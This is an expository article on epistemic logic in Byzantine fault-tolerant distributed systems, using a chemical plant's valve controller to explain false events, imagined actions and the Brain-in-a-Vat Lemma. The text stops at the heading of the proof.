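# Can an agent be fooled about its own actions? Brain-in-a-vat scenarios in formal models of distributed agents

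## What does it mean for an agent to be wrong about what it did?

Computer scientists use epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, to work out what each part of a distributed system (a set of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages) can determine about itself and the other parts. Each part has only its own record to rely on, so a fault that corrupts the record can leave a machine with a record of events that never happened. The extreme case, in which the whole record is false, is called a brain-in-a-vat scenario, after the imagined brain in philosophy whose every experience comes from a machine.

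For example, a controller at a chemical plant might have the job of opening a valve when a tank fills up and then reporting the opening to the pump station. Its log contains an entry for each action, but the valve never moved and no report went out, because a memory fault wrote both entries. If the controller checks what it has done, it can only reread the log. Adding a position sensor would help against a jammed valve, but the sensor's reading also reaches the controller as a log entry, and a fault that can produce the entry for the opening can also produce one for the reading.

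Errors of this kind are possible once faults can take any form, and even a controller in perfect working order cannot rule them out. Fruzsa (2024), in *Agents’ Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, proves under broad assumptions about possible faults that if even one agent may fail, no agent can ever know that a particular event took place or that it is itself free of faults. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, show that agents can still be deceived in lock-step synchronous systems, where they share a perfect clock and every broadcast message reaches everyone in the round it is sent. These theorems concern what an agent can rule out and do not estimate how often a fault would write a complete and plausible false log. This would presumably be very rare by accident, though an intruder with access to the memory could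 do it on purpose.

### Agents, protocols and records

In this literature, an agent is any process that follows a protocol, exchanges messages and keeps a record of what it perceives. It need not have a mind. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) counts negotiators, robots, and the wires and message buffers inside a computer as agents.

The agent's record is its local history, which consists of its initial state and everything it has recorded since. The protocol determines which actions the agent may take based only on that history. It therefore permits the same actions in any two situations that produce the same local history, even if the facts differ. If the protocol requires the controller to stand by after sending its report, the controller with the false log also stands by, even though the valve is closed and the tank is full.

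Everything outside the agents belongs to the environment, the part of the model that schedules events, delivers messages and causes faults. The environment has a record of its own, which is always accurate and which no agent can read. This is a modelling device, but it does important work, because it guarantees a fact of the matter about whether the valve moved. A run is one complete possible course of the system. For each time *t* it gives the environment's record and the local history of each of the *n* agents:

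*r*(*t*) = (*r*<sub>ε</sub>(*t*), *r*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *r*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)).

Systems differ in what the agents can assume about time. In an asynchronous system, agents may be arbitrarily slow and messages may take arbitrarily long, so an agent that has heard nothing cannot tell whether a message is late or was never sent. In the asynchronous model that Schlögl and colleagues start from, agents cannot even count rounds, because a round that brings an agent neither an event nor a prompt to act leaves no trace in its history. In a synchronous system, as Fruzsa defines it, both speeds and delays have upper bounds, so the agents can proceed in rounds, and a pump station that has heard nothing by the end of a round can draw a conclusion from that. The result for perfect clocks is therefore more surprising than the one for asynchronous systems, since one might expect an agent to be able to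 use the regularity of rounds to catch a false memory.

### Crashes, omissions and arbitrary faults

The mildest fault is a crash, in which the agent stops permanently, possibly halfway through sending its messages. Everything it logged before the crash is accurate. An omission fault loses messages as they leave or arrive. If the valve controller has one, it opened the valve and issued the report, but the report never reached the line. Its log may now be misleading about what the pump station has received, but every entry still records an action the controller took.

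Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, models these faults in one formal scheme. A fault can alter a message at the sender, alter it at the receiver, or alter the agent's stored state after the agent has updated it. In the usual omission models, faults affect only messages. The scheme allows corrupted states, but the paper's main result, on protocols that decide as early as possible, assumes that no fault alters an agent's record of its own actions, which is false in the valve case.

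A Byzantine fault is an arbitrary fault, whether caused by breakdown or sabotage. It may make an agent break its protocol, send contradictory messages to different recipients, perceive events that did not occur, or misrecord its own actions. Misrecording takes several forms, including recording an action when the agent took none, as the controller did. An agent is correct if it has suffered no fault up to the time in question, and faulty otherwise.

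Designers usually fix a number *f*, with 0 < *f* < *n*, as the largest number of agents that may become faulty in one run. Any agent might become faulty, and the agents are not told which ones do. Since *f* is only an upper limit, a plant with *n* = 4 controllers and *f* = 1 may run for years without a fault, and the theorems about ignorance still apply to it throughout.

### Knowledge as truth in every look-alike situation

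Engineers have long talked informally about what machines know. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of a sender that receives an acknowledgement, so it "knows" its packet has arrived and can safely discard it. They made such talk exact by adapting an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book on epistemic logic. On Hintikka's account, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. For a machine, these situations are points, each a pair of a run and a time, and the machine considers a point possible if it cannot distinguish that point from the current one.

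The definition needs a set *R* of possible runs and a rule π fixing which basic statements are true at each point. Together they make up an interpreted system *I* = (*R*, π). Agent *i* knows a statement φ at time *t* of run *r*, written *K*<sub>i</sub>φ, under the following condition:

(*I*, *r*, *t*) ⊨ *K*<sub>i</sub>φ if and only if (*I*, *r*′, *t*′) ⊨ φ for every run *r*′ in *R* and every time *t*′ such that *r*′<sub>i</sub>(*t*′) = *r*<sub>i</sub>(*t*).

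The agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every point where the agent has the same local history as it has now. In an asynchronous system, these points may lie at different times, since the agent may not know what time it is.

Suppose only two runs are possible at the plant. In the working run, the controller opens the valve and sends its report. In the faulty run, it does neither, and a fault writes the two entries in its local history. The controller ends both runs with the same local history, so it must also end them with the same knowledge.

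| Statement | Working run | Faulty run | Does the controller know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve opened | true | false | no |
| The log contains an entry for the opening | true | true | yes |
| The controller is correct | true | false | no |
| The controller is faulty | false | true | no |

The last column also holds in the working run. In that run the valve opened, the log is accurate and no fault has occurred, but the controller still does not know that the valve opened.

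Knowledge in this sense is always true. An agent knows φ only if φ holds at every point where the agent has the same local history, and the actual point is one of these. So the controller with the false log does not know anything false, but it lacks knowledge that it would have had in a system without such faults. Whether it also has a false belief depends on how one defines belief.

To show that an agent does not know φ, it is enough to find one look-alike point at which φ is false, because knowledge requires φ to be true at every look-alike point. The standard proof starts from the actual run and changes it, without changing the agent's local history, until φ is false. The main theorem about false memories uses the same method to replace an agent's entire past.

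The definition ignores probability, so the faulty run counts as much as the working run, however improbable it is. An engineer may well object that this is too strict. An agent knows a fact only if its record guarantees it, so it can have good grounds for believing something it does not know. In another respect the definition is generous, since Halpern and Moses credit the agent with every fact that follows from its information, even if it could never carry out the deduction. A better program for analysing the log therefore cannot give the agent knowledge that it lacks under this definition.

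What an agent knows also depends on which runs the designer includes in *R*. If *f* = 0, *R* no longer contains the faulty run, so the controller knows that the valve opened, even though its log is the same. *Framing Faultiness Kripke Style*, by van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, stresses that the mere possibility of Byzantine agents reduces what all agents can know, whether or not any are present.

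### From treacherous generals to false memories

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport had noticed that presenting a problem as a story could attract a lot of attention to it, so he chose a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read it.

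"The Byzantine Generals Problem" contains an argument based on situations that an agent cannot tell apart. A commander sends orders to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying, or the commander may be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, so he must act the same way in both cases. Loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is ordered to retreat must retreat, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger armies. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 for *n* generals and *f* traitors. They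 also advise readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results.

In this story, the only doubts are about other people. Lieutenant 1 may wonder who is lying, but has no reason to doubt that the order to attack arrived.

Epistemic logic offered a more rigorous way to reason about situations an agent cannot tell apart. According to *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025), fault-tolerant computing played a key role in establishing it as a field within computer science. Halpern and Moses first presented their framework in 1984, and the 1995 book by Fagin and colleagues gave the subject a full textbook treatment. But Halpern and Moses's 1990 paper defines a processor's history as its initial state together with the messages it has sent and received. This history can include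 a sent message only if the processor sent it, so the processor knows what it sent by definition, and the framework cannot express the possibility that it is wrong.

Later work added only mild faults. Dwork and Moses analysed crashes, and Moses and Tuttle analysed omissions. Several papers from this period have "Byzantine" in the title but treat nothing worse than crashes and lost messages. The one earlier attempt at truly Byzantine faults that Fruzsa knows of is a 1989 paper by Michel, but it only allows a faulty agent to behave in ways that some correct execution could also produce.

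*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) gave the first epistemic analysis of how information spreads among Byzantine agents, which can fail in arbitrary ways. In an asynchronous system without such agents, news of a distant event can reach an agent only along a chain of delivered messages, even if agents crash or messages disappear. A single Byzantine agent in the chain can fabricate evidence for anything. When agents report directly, the traditional remedy is to wait for *f* + 1 confirmations, since at most *f* can come from faulty agents. But the paper's framework also allows a faulty agent to receive messages that nobody sent and to have false memories of its own actions. A pump station that counts *f* + 1 confirmations of the valve's opening is counting entries in its own log, and if the pump station is the faulty agent,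 other agents may have sent none of them.

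## How does the model separate what an agent did from what it recorded?

In the framework of Halpern and Moses, a processor's history contains a sent message only if the processor sent it. A model of false memories needs two accounts of each round, one of what happened and one of what the agent recorded, together with rules for how they can differ. Kuznets and colleagues supplied these in 2019, and Fruzsa gives the full definitions.

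Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, explains why the older framework could not simply be extended to cover arbitrary faults. In that framework, an agent's local history determines what it knows, and its knowledge guides what it does. Crashes and lost messages fit easily, because the agent only fails to do something its protocol required. But a Byzantine agent can do anything, so if its knowledge had to account for its actions, that knowledge might have to be inconsistent, which the logic forbids. Faulty sensors cause a different problem, because the agent must be able to be mistaken, but whatever it knows is true by definition.

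The 2019 framework attributes every faulty action to the environment, so a faulty agent keeps its knowledge but loses control of what it does. The framework puts mistakes in the agent's local history, where a fault can write entries for things that never happened. This requires giving up designers' routine assumption that every message an agent receives was actually sent.

A small plant with three agents illustrates this. Agent 2 monitors a tank and sends the message OPEN to agent 1, the valve controller, when the tank is full. Agent 1 opens the valve and sends the message DONE to agent 3, the pump station. Here *n* = 3 and *f* = 1, so any of the three agents may become faulty, but at most one per run.

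### Two forms of every action and event

Each action or event has a local form, which the agent records, and a global form, which appears only in the environment's record. The global form contains more information.

| What happens | Local form | Global form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 notices that the tank is full | tank full | external(2, tank full) |
| Agent 2 sends OPEN to agent 1 | send(1, OPEN) | gsend(2, 1, OPEN, 60) |
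| Agent 1 receives OPEN from agent 2 | recv(2, OPEN) | grecv(1, 2, OPEN, 60) |
| Agent 1 opens the valve | open valve | internal(1, open valve) |

The number 60 is a message identifier. The model computes each identifier from the sender, the recipient, the message, the copy number and the time of sending, so no two copies share a number. Fruzsa suggests 2<sup>i</sup> · 3<sup>j</sup> · 5<sup>m</sup> · 7<sup>k</sup> · 11<sup>t</sup> for copy *k* of a message with code *m* that agent *i* sends to agent *j* at time *t*. If OPEN has code 1 and agent 2 sends the master copy (*k* = 0) to agent 1 at time 0, this gives 2² · 3 · 5 = 60. The same message sent at time 1 would get 660.

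Agents never see these identifiers, because an identifier shows when the message was sent and an asynchronous agent has no access to the global clock. Suppose agent 2 sends OPEN at time 0 and again at time 1, and only one copy arrives. Agent 1 records recv(2, OPEN) whichever copy it receives.

An action starts in the local form, as something the agent's protocol permits, and the environment translates it into the global form. An event starts in the global form, with the environment, and enters the agent's record in the local form. A single function, σ, produces everything that enters an agent's record. It deletes message identifiers, the commands that wake agents up, and any mark showing that an entry is false.

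### False events leave the same record as real ones

For every event *E* that agent *i* could perceive, the model includes a false counterpart, fake(*i*, *E*), in which the agent perceives *E* although *E* did not happen. In fake(1, grecv(1, 2, OPEN, 60)), for example, agent 1 receives an instruction that agent 2 never sent. The environment's record contains the whole expression, including the word "fake". When σ prepares the entry for agent 1, it deletes that word and the identifier, leaving recv(2, OPEN), the same entry that a real delivery produces.

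So an agent in the model cannot tell the two apart, and Fruzsa lists this among the model's central assumptions. Real faults often leave traces, such as a corrupted line or a failed checksum. The model can accommodate this, since a corrupted line is just a different entry. It requires only that a perfect forgery be possible.

A false event is only an agent's error about what happened in the environment. A tank, for example, either fills or does not, whatever an agent records. The environment's protocol represents the physical laws of the system, and Kuznets and colleagues do not consider the possibility that the environment violates it. A related consistency rule prevents an agent from perceiving a real event in the same round as a false event that would leave the same entry, so the agent cannot be both right and wrong about one event in one round.

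This can happen with actions. The controller might open the valve correctly in the same round that a fault also writes an entry for the opening. Since the record of a round is a set, the log would show the opening only once.

Agents in this framework have perfect recall, meaning that each round can only add to the record. A fault can write a false entry but cannot alter an old one, so the 2019 framework has no direct counterpart to an intruder who rewrites last week's log. In van der Meyden's scheme, a fault can alter what an agent has already stored, though not its reading of the time. This difference probably matters little for questions about knowledge, because an agent's knowledge depends on the record it ends up with. If faults could have written the same false entries last week, the agent is in the same position as if an intruder had rewritten the log later.

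### An action and the record of it

A false event is purely an error of perception, but a faulty action can also break the protocol, so the notation has two slots. In fake(*i*, *A* ↦ *A*′), agent *i* does *A* and records *A*′. Either slot may contain "noop", meaning that the agent does nothing or records nothing. The table shows the cases for the valve controller in plain words.

| Form | What agent 1 does | What agent 1 records |
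|---|---|---|
| fake(1, close valve ↦ open valve) | closes the valve | that it opened the valve |
| fake(1, send DONE ↦ noop) | sends DONE to agent 3 | nothing |
| fake(1, noop ↦ open valve) | nothing | that it opened the valve |
| fake(1, noop ↦ noop), or fail(1) for short | nothing | nothing |
| fake(1, open valve ↦ open valve), or fake(1, open valve) for short | opens the valve, whether or not its protocol permits this | that it opened the valve |

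The framework puts no restriction on the pairs. An agent can mistake any action for any other, or for inaction.

When agent 1 sends DONE and records nothing, the message is real and can arrive normally. If it does, agent 3 correctly perceives the delivery, although what the message reports may be untrue. Agent 3's log is then accurate, while agent 1's omits the send.

An imagined action is one that the agent records but never takes, as in fake(1, noop ↦ open valve). It has no effect outside the agent's own record. If agent 1 imagines sending DONE, the environment will never deliver that message, because agent 1 never sent it.

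Under the fault fail(1), agent 1 does nothing and records nothing. The only effect is that agent 1 now counts as faulty. This kind of fault is convenient in proofs because it makes an agent faulty without changing any agent's record.

In the last row of the table, the agent's record is accurate but the action did not come from its protocol. An agent can sometimes detect this kind of fault by comparing its record with what its protocol allowed.

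### Why the environment answers for faulty actions

Kuznets and colleagues attribute a saboteur's actions to the environment, and they justify this by asking who should be responsible when an agent violates its protocol. A malfunctioning agent tries to follow its protocol but fails for reasons outside its control, so it is natural to describe the failure as outside interference. A malicious agent has its own aims but pretends to follow the protocol that the others expect, so it can be described in the same way, as an agent with the expected protocol whose actions sometimes come from elsewhere. If agent 1 sends DONE while the valve is closed, the model uses the same kind of expression whether the agent has a defective transmitter or is a traitor.

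Moving the faults to the environment gives each agent one protocol in all runs, and the definition of knowledge applies to correct and faulty agents alike. This helps in practice because agents interpret messages using what they know in advance about each other's protocols, as Kuznets points out. If every traitor had its own protocol, there would be no fixed set of protocols for agents to know.

The model leaves out a real saboteur's plan, which has no place in the agent's protocol. The closest equivalent is a faulty action with an accurate record, so the saboteur has a log of the lies it told but no reason for telling them. This omission seems to matter little for questions about what an agent can rule out, since the answers depend on which records could arise, whatever the motive.

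### How a round unfolds

Time is measured in whole numbers, and the round *t*½ contains everything that happens after time *t* and no later than time *t* + 1. The model treats these events as simultaneous. In each round, the environment issues at most one of three system events to each agent. These system events determine whether the agent gets to act and whether it notices that a round has passed.

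| System event for agent *i* | Agent follows its protocol | Agent adds an entry even if nothing else happens | Agent becomes faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(*i*) | yes | yes | no |
| sleep(*i*) | no | yes | yes |
| hibernate(*i*) | no | no | yes |
| none | no | no | no |

Agents do not record system events. After go or sleep in an otherwise uneventful round, the agent adds an empty entry, which shows that a round has passed. An agent that receives no system event is slow but not faulty, since delays are normal in an asynchronous system. Asynchronous agents do not strictly need sleep and hibernate. Kuznets and colleagues included these events with synchronous systems in mind, where all correct agents act in the same rounds and missing a round is a fault.

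A round has five phases:

1. In the protocol phase, each agent's protocol gives the sets of actions it may take, based on its local history. The environment's protocol gives the sets of events that may happen at time *t*. There is always at least one option, which may be to do nothing.
2. In the adversary phase, a part of the environment called the adversary picks one option for each agent and one for the environment. The choice is arbitrary and stands in for chance.
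3. In the labelling phase, the environment translates the chosen actions into the global form and gives each message its identifier. The events are in the global form already.
4. In the filtering phase, the environment removes whatever is impossible in the circumstances.
5. In the updating phase, everything that remains goes into the environment's record in the global form. Each agent's own part goes into that agent's record in the local form.

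The environment's protocol depends on the time but not on anything that has happened. Kuznets and colleagues designed it this way to keep it impartial, since a protocol that depended on the history could favor particular outcomes. The drawback is that it may propose delivering a message that nobody sent. The filtering phase exists largely to catch such cases.

The environment filters each round in a fixed order. It first counts the agents that are already faulty and those that the proposed events would make faulty. If the total exceeds *f*, it removes every fault proposed for that round, including those of agents that were already faulty. It then removes each real delivery that has no matching message from the current round or an earlier one. A message sent through a fault counts as a match. After that, it removes the actions of every agent that did not receive go. If the environment checked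 deliveries before counting faulty agents, a delivery could survive because of a faulty sending that was later removed, and an agent would receive a message that nobody had sent. False deliveries pass the delivery check because an agent can imagine receiving a message that nobody sent.

The options in the environment's protocol determine which faults are possible in a given system, and one can restrict them to model crashes or omissions. The theorems about false memories assume a wide range of options, for example that the deceived agent is gullible, meaning that any faults can replace its real events.

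Some requirements concern a whole run and cannot be enforced round by round, so the framework excludes the runs that violate them. The usual example is a fair schedule, under which every agent receives go, sleep or hibernate infinitely often. An agent can then be idle forever only because of persistent faults. The last four phases form a template that one can change without altering the protocols. Schlögl and colleagues built on this with extensions that add assumptions such as reliable communication or synchronous agents, separately or in combination.

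### One round at the plant

Suppose that in round ½ agent 2 sent OPEN to agent 1 and the message arrived. At time 1, agent 1's record consists of its initial state and the entry recv(2, OPEN). Its protocol requires it to open the valve and send DONE if it has recorded OPEN and has not yet recorded an opening, and otherwise to do nothing. The protocols of agents 2 and 3 require no action in round 1½.

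In the protocol phase, agent 1 therefore has a single option, to open the valve and send DONE to agent 3. Suppose the adversary picks a set of three events for the environment: go(1), delivery of DONE from agent 1 to agent 3, and delivery of OPEN from agent 2 to agent 3. In the labelling phase, agent 1's actions become internal(1, open valve) and gsend(1, 3, DONE, 14850). Fruzsa's formula, with code 2 for DONE, gives the identifier 2 · 3³ · 5² · 11 = 14850.

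The filtering phase has no faults to count. It removes the delivery of OPEN to agent 3 because agent 2 never sent agent 3 anything. It keeps the delivery of DONE because agent 1 is sending a message with the same identifier in this round and has received go. It also keeps agent 1's actions because agent 1 has received go. The updating phase then writes the records.

In a second case, the adversary starts from the same point but picks a set of events without go(1). The set contains two imagined actions, one for opening the valve and one for sending DONE, and again a delivery of DONE to agent 3. Agent 1's protocol still offers the two real actions, but filtering removes them because agent 1 did not receive go. Filtering also removes the delivery, since an imagined message does not count as a sent one. The imagined actions remain because agent 1 is the only faulty agent and *f* = 1.

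| Record | Added in the working round | Added in the faulty round |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | go(1); internal(1, open valve); gsend(1, 3, DONE, 14850); grecv(3, 1, DONE, 14850) | fake(1, noop ↦ internal(1, open valve)); fake(1, noop ↦ gsend(1, 3, DONE, 14850)) |
| Agent 1 | open valve; send(3, DONE) | open valve; send(3, DONE) |
| Agent 2 | no entry | no entry |
| Agent 3 | recv(1, DONE) | no entry |

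Agent 1 has the same record after both rounds, so it will also act the same way afterwards if its protocol gives it only one option. Agent 2 cannot tell that a round has passed. In the faulty round, agent 3 cannot tell either, and it cannot know whether a report is late or does not exist.

The limit on the number of faulty agents can keep imagined actions out of an agent's log. If agent 3 had already suffered a fault in round ½, the two imagined actions would have brought the number of faulty agents to two, and filtering would have removed both actions. Agent 1 would then have skipped the round and added nothing to its log.

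### Correct, recorded and correctly occurred

To reason about such rounds, the logic needs basic statements whose truth depends on the environment's record as well as the agent's. Three of them do most of the work. At time *t* of a run *r*, for an action or event *o* in its local form:

- Agent *i* is correct if the environment's record up to time *t* contains no false event, faulty action, sleep or hibernate for agent *i*.
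- Agent *i* has recorded *o* if *o* is in its local history *r*<sub>i</sub>(*t*).
- For agent *i*, *o* has correctly occurred if at least one entry for *o* in its history comes from a real event, or from an action that the agent took by following its protocol.

At time 2, agent 1 has recorded the opening of the valve in both versions of the round, but the opening correctly occurred only in the working version. The instruction from agent 2 correctly occurred in both. A faulty agent's record can therefore be partly accurate, but the record does not show which part.

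An agent always knows whether it has recorded something, because that depends only on its local history. The other two statements depend on facts outside that history. As long as an agent is correct, everything it has recorded has correctly occurred, because no fault has added entries to its log. The converse does not hold, since after fail(1) agent 1 is faulty even though every entry in its log may still be accurate.

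An action that "did not correctly occur" may still have happened. In fake(1, open valve), the valve opens and agent 1 records it, but the opening does not count as a correct occurrence because it came from a fault.

"Correct" here means "not yet faulty", so an agent that will break down at time 5 is correct at time 2. Van der Meyden distinguishes this from the stronger property of never being faulty in the run, and shows that the literature has switched between the two. For the problem of simultaneous agreement, in which agents must all decide on the same value in the same round, Dwork and Moses seem to state the requirement for agents that never fail but in their proofs consider agents that have not failed yet. Fagin and colleagues use the weaker property, and Moses and Tuttle use the stronger one.

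For that problem, the difference is harmless under crash and omission faults, as long as at least one agent never fails. Van der Meyden's proof again relies on situations that agents cannot tell apart. If two agents have not failed so far, there is another possible run that is identical up to now and in which neither ever fails, even if one of them fails later in the actual run. In that other run they must decide together, because the requirement applies to agents that never fail. Their records are the same in both runs, so they also decide together in the actual one.

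"Not yet faulty" is the more useful notion for judging whether a record can be trusted, because a future fault cannot have corrupted what the agent has recorded so far. But an agent that becomes faulty cannot regain this status, so after the two imagined actions, agent 1 counts as faulty for the rest of the run, however well it behaves.

Real plants repair their controllers, so *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces operations that make a faulty agent correct again. Repairing the hardware is not enough, because the agent's memory may still contain false entries, and the agent needs information from other agents to bring its state back into line with the rest of the system. The paper therefore adds an operation that changes the facts in an agent's local state, for instance by deleting the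 record that it carried out a certain step. It uses a different kind of logic, which describes the situation just before and just after such a change, instead of extending the 2019 framework, in which a record only grows.

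## How can an agent's whole past be imagined without its noticing?

In the faulty round at the plant, the valve controller recorded two actions it never took, but the instruction that prompted them was real. The Brain-in-a-Vat Lemma extends the deception to everything the controller has recorded. According to the lemma, for any run of an asynchronous system and any time *t* after the start, there is a second possible run in which the controller has the same local history at time *t*. In that second run, faults produced every entry in the history, and no other agent has done or noticed anything. Kuznets points out that such a run exists even if every agent in the first run is correct.

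The lemma assumes that *f* ≥ 1 and that the environment can cause a wide enough range of faults. Its proof builds the second run round by round and consists mostly of checking that the model's rules allow that run.

### Rewriting a run

The simplest way to rewrite a run is to remove an event without changing the agent's history. In an asynchronous system without Byzantine agents, this generally works only if no chain of delivered messages leads from the event to the agent. Kuznets and colleagues attribute this limit to a 1986 result by Chandy and Misra. For example, if agent 2 never sends OPEN, agent 1 cannot receive it, so the entry recv(2, OPEN) disappears from agent 1's log.

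This limit disappears once faults can write log entries. The sending of OPEN can then be deleted if a fault writes the entry for its arrival in agent 1's log. But not every rewritten run is possible, because the changes have to be consistent with each other. If the sending is deleted but the real delivery is kept, the filtering phase removes the delivery because nobody sent the message, and agent 1's log changes.

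Kuznets and colleagues formalize the rewriting using interventions. An intervention for agent *i* takes the original run *r* and returns a pair of sets (*X*, *X*<sub>ε</sub>) for one round of the new run. *X* contains the actions that agent *i* takes by following its protocol, and *X*<sub>ε</sub> contains everything the environment does to agent *i*, including faults and system events such as go.

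Run modification builds a new run *r*′ from a run *r* by choosing an intervention for every agent in each of the first *t* rounds. These choices fix everything that happens up to time *t*. The new run starts from the same initial states as *r* and, after time *t*, continues in any way the protocols permit.

### Two ways to freeze an agent and one way to deceive it

The lemma needs only three interventions. CFreeze keeps an agent idle without a fault:

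CFreeze(*r*) = (∅, ∅).

The agent takes no action and the environment does nothing to it, which in an asynchronous system is only a delay. BFreeze keeps agent *j* just as idle but makes it faulty:

BFreeze<sub>j</sub>(*r*) = (∅, {fail(*j*)}).

Since fail(*j*) leaves no entry in an agent's local history, that history is the same under BFreeze as under CFreeze. Any of the idle agents can therefore be treated as faulty in the proof, as long as the total number of faulty agents does not exceed *f*.

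The third intervention, Fake, applies to agent *i*, the agent to be deceived. It gives *i* no actions of its own, so the first set is again empty. It fills the second set by going through what happened to *i* in the same round of the original run.

| Original round | Same round under Fake |
|---|---|
| a real event *E* | fake(*i*, *E*) |
| an action *A* that the agent took by following its protocol | fake(*i*, noop ↦ *A*) |
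| a false event or a faulty action | the same fault |
| go(*i*) or sleep(*i*) | sleep(*i*) |
| hibernate(*i*) or no system event | no system event |
| in every case | fail(*i*) in addition |

The first two rows do most of the deceiving. Real events become false ones, and real actions become imagined ones.

The system event go(*i*) cannot stay, because it would let the agent actually act. Deleting it could remove an empty entry from the record, so sleep(*i*) replaces it, keeping that entry without letting the agent act.

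The extra fail(*i*) covers rounds in which nothing happened to the agent. The other rules have nothing to convert in such a round, so without fail(*i*) the agent might not become faulty. Adding it makes the agent faulty from the first round on, whatever its log contains.

Fake leaves faults from the original run as they are. If a fault made the controller open the valve and record the opening in the original run, the same fault opens the valve in the new run too. The opening does not count as a correct occurrence, so the theorems below are unaffected. But Kuznets summarises the result by saying that none of the recorded actions and events took place, which is not quite true in this case. It would be true if Fake also turned each faulty action fake(*i*, *A* ↦ *A*′) into fake(*i*, noop ↦ *A*′). The agent would then have the same record without having done anything, and the rest of the proof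 would work as before.

### Three rounds at the plant

The plant has *n* = 3 agents, at most *f* = 1 of which may become faulty. In the original run, everything works. In round ½, agent 2 notices that the tank is full, and the environment issues go(1), though agent 1 has nothing to do yet. In round 1½, agent 2 sends OPEN, which reaches agent 1 in the same round. In round 2½, agent 1 opens the valve and sends DONE, and agent 3 receives it.

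Applying Fake to agent 1 and CFreeze to agents 2 and 3 in all three rounds produces the modified run. The message identifiers follow the same formula as before, so OPEN sent at time 1 has the number 660 and DONE sent at time 2 has 2 · 3³ · 5² · 11² = 163350.

| Round | Record | Added in the original run | Added in the modified run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Environment | go(1); external(2, tank full) | fail(1); sleep(1) |
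| | Agent 1 | empty entry | empty entry |
| | Agent 2 | tank full | no entry |
| | Agent 3 | no entry | no entry |
| 1½ | Environment | go(2); gsend(2, 1, OPEN, 660); grecv(1, 2, OPEN, 660) | fail(1); fake(1, grecv(1, 2, OPEN, 660)) |
| | Agent 1 | recv(2, OPEN) | recv(2, OPEN) |
| | Agent 2 | send(1, OPEN) | no entry |
| | Agent 3 | no entry | no entry |
| 2½ | Environment | go(1); internal(1, open valve); gsend(1, 3, DONE, 163350); grecv(3, 1, DONE, 163350) | fail(1); sleep(1); fake(1, noop ↦ internal(1, open valve)); fake(1, noop ↦ gsend(1, 3, DONE, 163350)) |
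| | Agent 1 | open valve; send(3, DONE) | open valve; send(3, DONE) |
| | Agent 2 | no entry | no entry |
| | Agent 3 | recv(1, DONE) | no entry |

Agent 1 has the same local history in both runs at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the modified run, agents 2 and 3 are still in their initial states at time 3. Agent 2 has not noticed a full tank or sent an instruction, the valve is still in its starting position, and no one has sent a report. Agent 1 is the only faulty agent, so the run stays within the limit on faulty agents.

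From time 3 on, the modified run follows the ordinary rules. Suppose the tank now really fills and agent 2 sends a real OPEN. Agent 1 receives it, but its log already contains an opening, so its protocol requires it to do nothing. The valve therefore stays closed, although agent 1 only imagined the earlier opening.

Asking for confirmation would not help agent 1. If agent 3 had acknowledged the report in a fourth round of the original run, agent 1's log would have had one more entry, and Fake would have turned the acknowledgement into a false event like the others.

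Rewriting all three rounds keeps the new run within the limit on faults. Changing only the last round would be enough to make the opening of the valve imaginary in this run, but in others it would break the limit. Suppose that agent 3 had suffered a fault in round ½ of the original run. Imagined actions in round 2½ would then make agent 1 the second faulty agent, and the filtering phase would remove those actions. Rewriting the run from the beginning prevents agent 3 from becoming faulty, which leaves the one permitted fault for agent 1. The lemma therefore covers every original run, including those in which other agents have already used up the limit.

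### What the environment has to permit

The modified run is possible only if the environment's protocol offers the altered sets of events. Three properties of agents guarantee that it does. In the table, *X* is any set of events that the environment's protocol offers at some time.

| Agent *i* is … | Condition | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| delayable | The protocol also offers *X* without any of agent *i*'s events. | to keep the other agents idle |
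| fallible | The protocol also offers *X* with fail(*i*) added. | to make chosen idle agents faulty |
| gullible | The protocol also offers *X* with all of agent *i*'s events replaced by any set *Y* of faults for agent *i*, if the resulting events are compatible. | to replace the deceived agent's events with those of Fake |

Here sleep and hibernate count as faults. Events are compatible if they satisfy the consistency rules for a single round, such as the rule that an agent receives at most one system event.

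Gullibility is the strongest requirement, because the environment must be able to replace the agent's real events in any round with any faults. As Kuznets and colleagues note, a gullible agent is always delayable. The set *Y* may be empty, and replacing an agent's events with nothing makes it skip the round. But a gullible agent need not be fallible, since fallibility requires that the agent can fail while its real events still happen.

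A fourth condition is that the whole system must be non-excluding. This means it has at least one possible run, and any finite beginning that obeys the rules in every round can be extended to a run that also meets the requirements on whole runs, such as a fair schedule.

Requiring a fair schedule usually causes no difficulty. In the modified run, agents 2 and 3 have received no system event by time 3, but the environment can still wake them infinitely often afterwards. If agent 2 were required to act before time 3, the three modified rounds would still obey every rule for single rounds, but no run in *R* could begin with them. They would then not count as a possibility for agent 1, because knowledge depends only on the runs in *R*.

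### The proof

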